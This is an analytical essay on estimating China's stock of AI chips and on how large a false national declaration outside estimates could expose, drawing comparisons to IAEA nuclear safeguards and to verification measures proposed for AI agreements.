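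ChinaTalk's figure of 170,000 is harder to judge because it covers all years. Cambricon sold about 156,000 chips of every kind in 2024 and 2025, so ChinaTalk's count can be right only if at least 14,000 came from other years. Epoch AI regards earlier data center chips as a negligible part of the stock. But the gap between 170,000 and 135,000 is only about 9,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the chips in China.

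The annual report is more useful as a test of the revenue method on a Chinese company. Cambricon's data center business brought in 6.48 billion yuan in 2025. In September of that year, reports gave the Siyuan 590's market price as 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. An analyst without the unit count could have calculated:

- at 80,000 yuan each, 81,000 chips
- at 60,000, 108,000
- at 46,560, the average price in 2024, 139,000

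The first figure is 27% too low and the last is 26% too high. Large customers presumably paid less than the market price. Cambricon's average price also rose by about a quarter in a year, as more companies competed for its chips. These errors are similar in size to the one SemiAnalysis's price would have caused for Hoppers.

ChinaTalk expects that Chinese chipmakers planning to go public will reveal more about their shipments in their prospectuses. For Iluvatar, one of the smaller makers, ChinaTalk counts 53,000 chips up to June 2025, while IDC's percentages imply about 50,000 in 2025 alone. Both can be right only if Iluvatar sold a large part of its chips in 2025, and yearly sales figures would show whether it did.

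### The smuggling forecasts of 2023

Early forecasts of chip smuggling were very small by today's standards. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that hundreds of restricted chips would enter the country in 2023, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. For 2025, it estimated 5,500 chips, with an interval of 150 to 200,000. The 2025 forecast was conditional on people linked to the Chinese state trying to smuggle chips on a large scale and governments taking no new measures to stop them.

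Grunewald and Aird considered two ways of smuggling chips. Shell companies placing small orders with distributors might obtain 1,500 chips in 2025, and cloud companies set up as fronts might obtain 14,000 by buying in bulk. Their overall estimate was well below 14,000, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) followed three weeks later. It estimated that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, although its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Grunewald and Fist later described their 2023 forecast as a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would arrive in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. In June 2025 they put the median for 2024 at 140,000, about eleven times as high.

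That doesn't make the original forecast wrong. Someone who gives even odds of "more than 12,500" has not ruled out 140,000. The question is how much probability the forecast gave to numbers that high, and for the 2025 forecast it is possible to work this out. A lognormal distribution with Grunewald and Aird's median and interval has a 20% chance of exceeding 25,000 chips, which is the probability they published, so the shape is probably right. The same distribution gives:

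- a 5% chance of more than 110,000 chips, the lower limit of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for 2025
- a 2% chance of more than 216,000, ChinaTalk's median
- a chance of less than 2% of more than 280,000, Epoch AI's median

So the 2023 forecast treated nearly the whole range that Epoch AI now considers likely as a remote possibility.

Later evidence clearly favors a number above the old median of 5,500. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China, and those servers alone would contain about 16,000 chips. Prosecutors still have to prove the amount, but they would have to be wrong about most of it for the old median to be correct.

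It is much less clear that the newer estimates are right. If the true number for 2025 were 60,000 chips, the 2023 median would be too low by a factor of eleven, but its interval would still include that number, while Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's intervals would not. Of these intervals, the widest has the best chance of containing the true number.

The 2023 work predicted larger smuggling efforts, and Epoch AI thinks this prediction has been borne out. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also fit the bulk buying that Grunewald and Aird considered the more productive route. The reporting changed most. In 2023, journalists were finding tens of chips at a time, but a year later they were finding sellers who dealt in hundreds or thousands. Grunewald and Fist took this as evidence that a concerted effort was underway.

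They may have overcorrected slightly. They wrote that the evidence strongly suggested at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but their own distribution gives that only about a 60% chance.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI newsletter of July 26, 2025, Blablová and Rahman compared China's sources of chips in 2024 and wrote that smugglers had likely moved "tens of thousands" of high-performance Nvidia chips. They gave no model or interval. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for 2024, with a lower limit of 66,000. "Tens of thousands" is consistent with the lower limit but not with the estimate of 169,000.

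The newsletter also repeated a report that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Epoch AI now uses 400,000. Evidence for a higher number was already available. In a footnote, Blablová and Rahman mentioned an estimate that TSMC had shipped more than 2 million 910B dies to companies acting for Huawei, but they did not work out how many chips Huawei could make from those dies.

The Supermicro news raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 72,000 H100e, about half of what Epoch AI attributes to the alleged scheme. An increase smaller than the full amount makes sense because the model already allowed for undiscovered smuggling, but no one knows whether half is right.

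Some corrections fix counting errors and need no new evidence about the world. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), its ownership database had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again in the category for other owners. Fixing this in April removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, and made the database consistent with Epoch AI's sales figures. The mistake did not affect the count of chips in China, but 1 million H100e is more than half of that count, so an error that is small relative to the world total can be very large relative to one country's.

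| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change | Later figure within the earlier interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 (Grunewald and Fist) | 12,500, if attempted at scale | 140,000 | 11 times as high | Yes, within the simulated range |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 (Grunewald and Aird; then ChinaTalk and Epoch AI) | 5,500, if attempted at scale | 216,000 and 280,000 | 39 and 51 times as high | No, the upper limit was 200,000 |
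| Chips smuggled in 2024 (Blablová and Rahman; then Epoch AI) | "Tens of thousands" | 169,000 | 2 to 17 times as high | No interval given |
| Ascend 910Bs made in 2024 (Blablová and Rahman; then Epoch AI) | 200,000 | 400,000 | Twice as high | No interval given |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 240,000 | 312,000 | 30% higher | No earlier interval given |
| World total in the ownership database (Epoch AI) | About 1 million H100e too high | Corrected | 5% lower | Bookkeeping error |

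### Which methods missed by percentages and which by multiples

The smaller errors came from methods that start with a total covering every chip and divide it up. Nvidia's and Cambricon's revenue covers every chip they sold, and TSMC's packaging capacity covers every Trainium2. An analyst can still get the price or the split wrong, but errors of 15–30% seem typical, even when the price estimates are fairly inaccurate.

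The larger errors and revisions came from methods that scale up from what is visible. Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, and the medians for smuggling have risen by factors of 11 to 51. Of these, only the Trainium2 estimate is a known error, but the smuggling estimates disagree so widely that at least one in each comparison must be far off.

Huawei falls somewhere in between, because counts of dies and memory start from a total, but outsiders have to estimate that total too, and the early counts missed TSMC's dies. Some of the rival figures for 2025 were production plans, which are a different kind of evidence and can evidently turn out too high or too low. Intel planned to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 AI chips in 2025, then wrote off $361 million of inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that it came close to that target. Huawei seems to have made about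 twice as many Ascend chips as the Financial Times had reported it was planning.

Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, and ChinaTalk estimated their number by scaling up from visible cases. When remote access is included, about half of the total depends on this kind of scaling, because ChinaTalk estimated remote access by adding up known overseas projects and applying a multiplier for undiscovered ones.

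Court cases may soon provide true counts for parts of the smuggling trade. The Hao Global plea deal already supports such a count, and the Supermicro trial could show how many of the servers in that case reached China. These counts would not test the detection rate, because they include only chips that investigators found. Checking an estimate of all smuggling would require a count of all the restricted chips in China. The most likely source is a Chinese declaration, which the estimates are themselves supposed to check.

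## How large a false declaration an outside estimate could expose

An outside estimate can expose a false declaration only if the lie is large compared with the estimate's error. For China, that error is so large that the government could leave most of the country's chips out of its declaration before the comparison reliably showed it.

### The test

Suppose a country holds T chips and declares D, so it omits T − D. Analysts estimate the stock at E, with a standard error of s, which is roughly the typical size of their error. An inspector knows E and D but not T, so they have to test the declaration using the gap E − D.

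If the declaration is honest, the gap consists only of the analysts' error. When errors follow a bell curve, the estimate exceeds the truth by more than 1.645s in 5% of cases. An alarm set at a gap of 1.645s therefore goes off for 5% of honest declarations. For an omission to set it off 95% of the time, the average gap has to be another 1.645s beyond the alarm line:

- T − D = 1.645s + 1.645s = 3.29s

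This is the minimum detectable omission. An omission half that size sets off the alarm only half the time.

A 90% interval extends 1.645s on either side of the estimate, so its width is also 3.29s. The width of a published 90% interval is therefore a rough minimum detectable omission.

### China at the end of 2025

The following new calculation uses ChinaTalk's ranges for lawful imports and Chinese-made chips and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

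| Component | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 53,000 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 164,000 |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 420,000 |
| Total | 2.02 million | 1.5–3.0 million | about 450,000 |

For the first two components, the standard error is the width of the interval divided by 3.29. The smuggling estimate has a long upper tail, so its standard error comes from a lognormal curve fitted to the interval. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

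- √(53² + 164² + 420²) ≈ 454 thousand

Multiplying by 3.29 gives a minimum detectable omission of about 1.5 million H100e, or three quarters of the estimated stock. A country with 2.02 million H100e would have to declare as few as about 540,000, little more than China's lawful imports, for the test to detect the omission 95% of the time. With ChinaTalk's lower smuggling figures, the minimum detectable omission falls to about 1.2 million.

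Changing the error rates helps only if inspectors accept many more mistakes.

| False alarms | Detection | Multiple of s | Omission (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 3.61 | 1.6 million |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29 | 1.5 million |
| 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 760,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 1.64 | 740,000 |

China's official capacity figure for the end of 2025 can serve as a test declaration. A declaration would be flagged if it fell more than 740,000 H100s below the central estimate. If the official figure measures 16-bit performance, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is some 420,000 below the estimate and would pass. It would be flagged if it measures 8-bit performance, because it would then be 1.2 million below. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) labels the official figure for June 2025 as 16-bit, which suggests that the later figure is also 16-bit and would pass.

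### Skewed and correlated errors

The interval for the total extends 0.5 million H100e below the central estimate and 1 million above it, while the bell curve assumes equal distances. An inspector who used the interval would question any declaration below 1.5 million H100e, a stricter threshold than the bell curve's 1.28 million.

Because the upper tail is long, large omissions could still go undetected. If China really had 3 million H100e, a declaration of 1.5 million would fall within the interval.

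Errors in estimates like these probably grow with the size of the stock, so the test should use the ratio of the estimate to the declaration instead of the difference. The same reasoning, applied to logarithms, shows that the true stock has to be twice the declared one for the test to expose the false declaration. The factor of two is the interval's upper limit divided by its lower limit (3.0 ÷ 1.5). A country would therefore have to hide half its chips, which is 1 million H100e if it has 2 million and 1.5 million if it has 3 million.

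The test is weaker if the errors in the three components are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the minimum detectable omission rises to 1.8 million. With perfect correlation it is 2.1 million, which is more than the whole estimated stock, so the test would not reliably catch even a declaration of zero. The lower figures are more plausible, because Nvidia's revenue, Huawei's die supply and smuggling cases are quite different kinds of evidence.

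A second estimate of the same component adds less information the more its errors correlate with those of the first. For example, adding another smuggling estimate as precise as Epoch AI's, with an error correlation of 0.5 between the two, would lower the smallest false declaration that could be exposed only from 1.5 million to 1.3 million.

Differences in definition can cause false alarms too. A country that declared only working, installed chips could honestly report a fifth less than an outside estimate, or 400,000 H100e less in China's case. That shortfall is more than half the distance to the alarm line, and it raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 22%. Repeating the estimate wouldn't help, because the same difference would recur each time. Inspectors could move the alarm line down by 400,000, but a dishonest country could then hide 400,000 more.

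### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when it checks that states have not diverted plutonium or uranium from civilian plants. It compares the amount of material that should be there according to a plant's records with the amount found in a physical inventory. The difference is called material unaccounted for. Some difference is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error.

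*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a formula that the International Atomic Energy Agency once used to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect. The formula has the same factor of 3.29, for the same 5% chance of a false alarm and 95% chance of detection. Marvin Miller of MIT applied it to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1990. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The agency's goal was to detect 8 kilograms, which it treats as enough for a bomb.

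The chip estimate's standard error is 22% of the total, compared with 1% at Rokkasho. The closest match in the IAEA's table of expected errors is 25%, for nuclear waste storage.

AI chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted. For material in separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the unaccounted amount to be zero and investigates any other result. AI chips are also separate, identifiable items. The statistical test is necessary only because outsiders have no list of the chips and must estimate their number from dollar figures, die counts and court cases.

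The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) for stealing an amount small enough to pass as measurement error. A related trick is to report false losses, for example by overstating how much material went into waste. A government could similarly hide chips by falsely declaring that large numbers had failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would partly address this by letting governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction.

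Even a large discrepancy may take years to resolve. By 1994, a Japanese plutonium fuel plant at Tokaimura had about 69 kilograms unaccounted for, more than eight times the agency's goal. The operator said the material was stuck in the equipment and at first refused to cut the equipment open. After the dispute became public, the operator needed more than two years and $100 million to bring the figure below 10 kilograms, according to Lyman. The explanation seems to have been largely innocent, but no one could have shown that by calculation without access to the plant.

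### Hidden clusters and the limits in proposed agreements

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's technical advisers had to quantify four terms before they could judge whether safeguards worked: the significant quantity of material, the time allowed for detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of AI chips, but several draft agreements contain limits that could serve as one.

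*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collected these limits. Two of the proposals, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, limit operations per second. The table converts those two limits into numbers of H100s computing at 16 bits. At 8 bits, half as many chips would reach each limit.

| Limit | H100s | How many times larger the minimum detectable omission is |
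|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, prohibited above 10²⁰ operations per second | about 100,000 | 15 |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibited above 10¹⁹ | about 10,000 | 150 |
| Aguirre, license required above 10¹⁸ | about 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Miotti and colleagues, license required above 10¹⁷ | about 100 | 15,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring required above 16 H100e | 16 | about 94,000 |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By their figures, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would reach that total in under three hours. The loosest proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which the same cluster would reach in about four months.

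The comparison of totals would flag a declaration that omitted one such cluster about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest declaration. Even if the estimates were three times as precise, the comparison would still miss a cluster of this size most of the time.

The minimum detectable omission also grows with the stock. If China had 3.6 million H100e in October 2026, as IFP estimated, and the relative error stayed the same, it would already be about 2.6 million.

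### Testing one kind of chip at a time

A declaration that listed chips by model would allow a separate test for each model. It would also avoid the uncertain conversion to H100e, since an inspector comparing the declared number of Ascend 910Cs with a production estimate doesn't need to know how fast the chip is.

| Chips | Central estimate | Range | Omission the test would catch | Share of the estimate |
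|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 116,000 chips | 98,000–138,000 | 40,000 chips | 34% |
| H20 | 1.5 million chips | 1.24–1.79 million | 550,000 chips (82,000 H100e) | 37% |
| Huawei Ascends from 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 450,000–620,000 | 170,000 H100e | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 466,000 chips | 211,000–1.1 million | 890,000 chips | 191% |

The H800 and H20 ranges reflect only uncertainty about price, so they aren't true 90% intervals, but they look reasonable. Epoch AI's counts of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China differed from the disclosed totals by 8% and 15%. A standard error of about 12% would be consistent with those differences, and it gives a minimum detectable omission of 40%.

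The test on lawful imports would probably expose a declaration that left out H800s totalling 40,000 H100e, while the test on the national total needs an omission almost 40 times as large.

Checking a declaration separately for each chip model depends on sorting the chips correctly. Blablová and Rahman wrote that most of the roughly one million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China in 2024 were H800s and H20s, although the United States had restricted the H800 in October 2023. If an analyst counted 50,000 H20s as H800s, an honest declaration would appear to omit 50,000 H800s and would fail the check.

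More tests also mean more false alarms. With nine chip models and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an honest declaration would have a 37% chance of failing at least one test. Keeping the overall rate at 5% requires a higher alarm line for each model, which raises the minimum detectable omission to about 4.2s. For the H800, that is 51,000 chips instead of 40,000.

The smallest omission of smuggled chips that the test can reliably catch is almost twice the central estimate of how many were smuggled, so a government could leave out every smuggled chip and often pass. Individual cases like those in Epoch AI's database would be better evidence. They could show that a declaration of zero was false, but not how many chips were missing.

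### A government that has read the estimates

The easiest false declaration would list the well-documented chips in full and leave out the rest. American companies know how many H20s they sold, so a government that declared 1.5 million of them would reveal nothing new to its rivals. Smuggled chips have no comparable record.

Suppose China's stock matches the central estimates exactly, and it declares all its lawful and Chinese-made chips but no smuggled ones. It would declare 1.36 million H100e and omit 660,000, enough for six clusters of 100,000. The bell-curve test would flag this declaration only 43% of the time. Declaring another 150,000 H100e would lower the chance of detection to about 30% and bring the declared total inside the published interval.

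Even these percentages apply only if the government chooses its declaration without seeing the outside estimate. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have published their estimates, along with the code and the ranges for each component, so a government can work out where the alarm line is likely to be and declare slightly more than that. If the line were 1.28 million chips, it could declare 1.3 million and be certain of passing, however many it really had.

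The 95% detection rate would mean very little if the alarm were based on a published estimate, because a careful liar would never set it off. The declarations that did would come from careless liars and from honest governments whose stocks analysts had overestimated.

Keeping part of the evidence secret would limit how much a government could safely omit from its declaration, because it would have to guess the other state's estimate and leave a larger margin. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government has a credible secret estimate. But secret evidence is harder to use in a dispute, because the accuser may not want to reveal how it knows.

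Asking for more than a single total would also make lying harder, because a false list of sites, owners and serial numbers has to agree with thousands of invoices and shipping records in other countries.

### Tracing chips and searching for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the world total to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, they find that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to a company. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of these chips, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

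Koopmanschap and Barten give their figures in chips, but the unit must be H100e, because China bought more than 1.12 million H20s alone. Their final figure of one million is a judgment, since they don't calculate how much of the 4.5 million could be traced. The limit applies only to chips that appear in the production data. Early estimates of Huawei's output missed more than 2 million dies from TSMC, so a world total can also have large gaps.

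Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has identified specific facilities for only 15% of the 20.2 million. Satellites can find more, but mainly at large sites. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

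They conclude that sites above 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Satellite searches and national estimates therefore fail in different ways. If China hid 1.5 million H100e in 15 sites of 100,000 each, satellites would have a good chance of finding some of the sites. If it spread the same chips over 1,500 sites of 1,000 each, satellites would probably miss nearly all of them, and the national estimate would be the better check.

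Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect smaller sites to become a serious problem because developers are learning to train one model across several distant data centers. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of a 100,000-chip cluster. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

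They therefore favor tracking chips over searching for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories can make the chips, while hundreds of data centers are large enough to attract attention, and most of those contain no AI chips. Inspectors would first locate existing chips from declarations and site visits, or record new ones as they leave the factory, and then use cameras or features on the chips to make sure they aren't moved.

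Tracking works well for new chips but depends on a complete first inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if an agreement tracked all new chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only at the start. An outside estimate would be most useful then, and it would have to cover years of past sales, production and smuggling.

### Using a gap to direct inspections

A gap between an estimate and a declaration can give inspectors a reason to ask questions, even if it doesn't prove a violation. The IAEA, for example, may request a special inspection when it considers a state's information inadequate. Under an additional agreement that many states have signed, it can also visit certain sites to resolve an inconsistency. It doesn't have to show that nuclear material is missing before doing either.

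The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar procedure. A country that doubts another's compliance can send it a formal question, which the other must answer within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the first country can request a challenge inspection.

When an alarm leads only to a question, inspectors can accept more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the test would have an 80% chance of catching an omission of 760,000 H100e. Lyman argues for accepting more false alarms in nuclear inspections too, pointing out that people accept occasional ones at airport security for the sake of safety.

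Comparisons by chip model are more useful to inspectors than national totals, because a shortfall of 600,000 chips in a national total doesn't show where to look. If the missing chips were known to be H20s, inspectors could start with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which ordered H20s in very large numbers.

However, inspectors who visited a suspicious site and found nothing would still not know whether the estimate was wrong or the chips were elsewhere. A government accused too often on weak evidence might also stop cooperating. The Tokaimura case shows how long an operator can resist even when the discrepancy is well measured.

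### Which data would narrow the range

Serial numbers would help most with lawful imports. If Nvidia and the server makers gave inspectors the serial numbers of every H20 they sold to China, inspectors could pick some at random and ask to see the chips. The IAEA uses a formula for samples of this kind, where N is the number of items on the list, m is the number missing and β is the acceptable chance of overlooking them all:

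- n = N × (1 − β^(1/m))

If China had hidden 5% of its 1.5 million H20s, or 75,000 chips, inspectors would need to ask for only 60 chips, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden chip. The revenue estimate, however, can't reliably detect an omission of less than 37%.

Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, such as failure or resale. If 2% were missing for such reasons, a sample of 60 would probably include at least one of them. Inspectors would need a sample of about 170, which is still tiny, to distinguish a 2% loss from a 7% one.

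However, better records of lawful imports would barely improve the check on the national total. Even if inspectors knew the lawful count exactly, the smallest omission they could detect would still be about 1.5 million H100e, because smuggling accounts for about 85% of the variance.

The same sampling could reduce the uncertainty about smuggling if inspectors used it outside China. Nvidia has said it sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips to the rest of the world. If smugglers had moved 450,000 of those to China, about 64 in a random sample of 1,000 would no longer be with their recorded owners. The sampling error would be about 8 chips, equivalent to about 54,000 of the 7 million, or 77,000 H100e. That is less than a fifth of the current standard error for smuggling.

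The table shows how this would change the test. Its last row also assumes a standard error of 60,000 H100e for Chinese-made chips, about what Epoch AI's intervals for Huawei imply.

| Data available | Standard error of the total | Minimum detectable omission |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates only | 450,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| Exact count of lawful imports | 450,000 | 1.5 million |
| Sample of 1,000 chips sold outside China | 190,000 | 620,000 |
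| All of these, plus better counts of Chinese-made chips | 98,000 | 320,000 |

These are best cases, because some chips missing from their owners would have gone to countries other than China, and some owners would refuse inspections. The sample would also need to cover every region, because smugglers have concentrated on Southeast Asia. Even so, checking 1,000 chips would improve the national estimate more than having a perfect record of Nvidia's legal sales to China.

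Export notifications would help show where missing chips went. The IAEA collects reports from both the sender and the receiver of nuclear material, compares them, and tells states where they differ. Current customs records allow only a rough version of this comparison for chips because they combine AI servers with other equipment. If exporters had to report each shipment's chip models and serial numbers, inspectors could identify which servers left Malaysia and never reached their declared destination.

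Chips could also report their own locations. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that exchange signals with servers around the world, which calculate a rough location from the response times. This could replace much of the manual sampling, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be elsewhere. Existing chips would need new firmware or an added processor, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to update the firmware. A smuggled chip that didn't respond would then be indistinguishable from any other chip without the update.

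ChinaTalk recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. This requirement would mostly improve estimates of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a Chinese declaration probably wouldn't include.

Foreign records can help count Chinese-made chips only indirectly. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory is still the near-term limit on Huawei's output. Delivery records for that memory would set a maximum for the number of chips that use it, though not for the 950PR. No American company has the serial numbers of Huawei's chips. Chinese-made chips supply about half of the computing power inside China, and a count of them as precise as the one for H20s would have to come from Huawei and the other Chinese makers.
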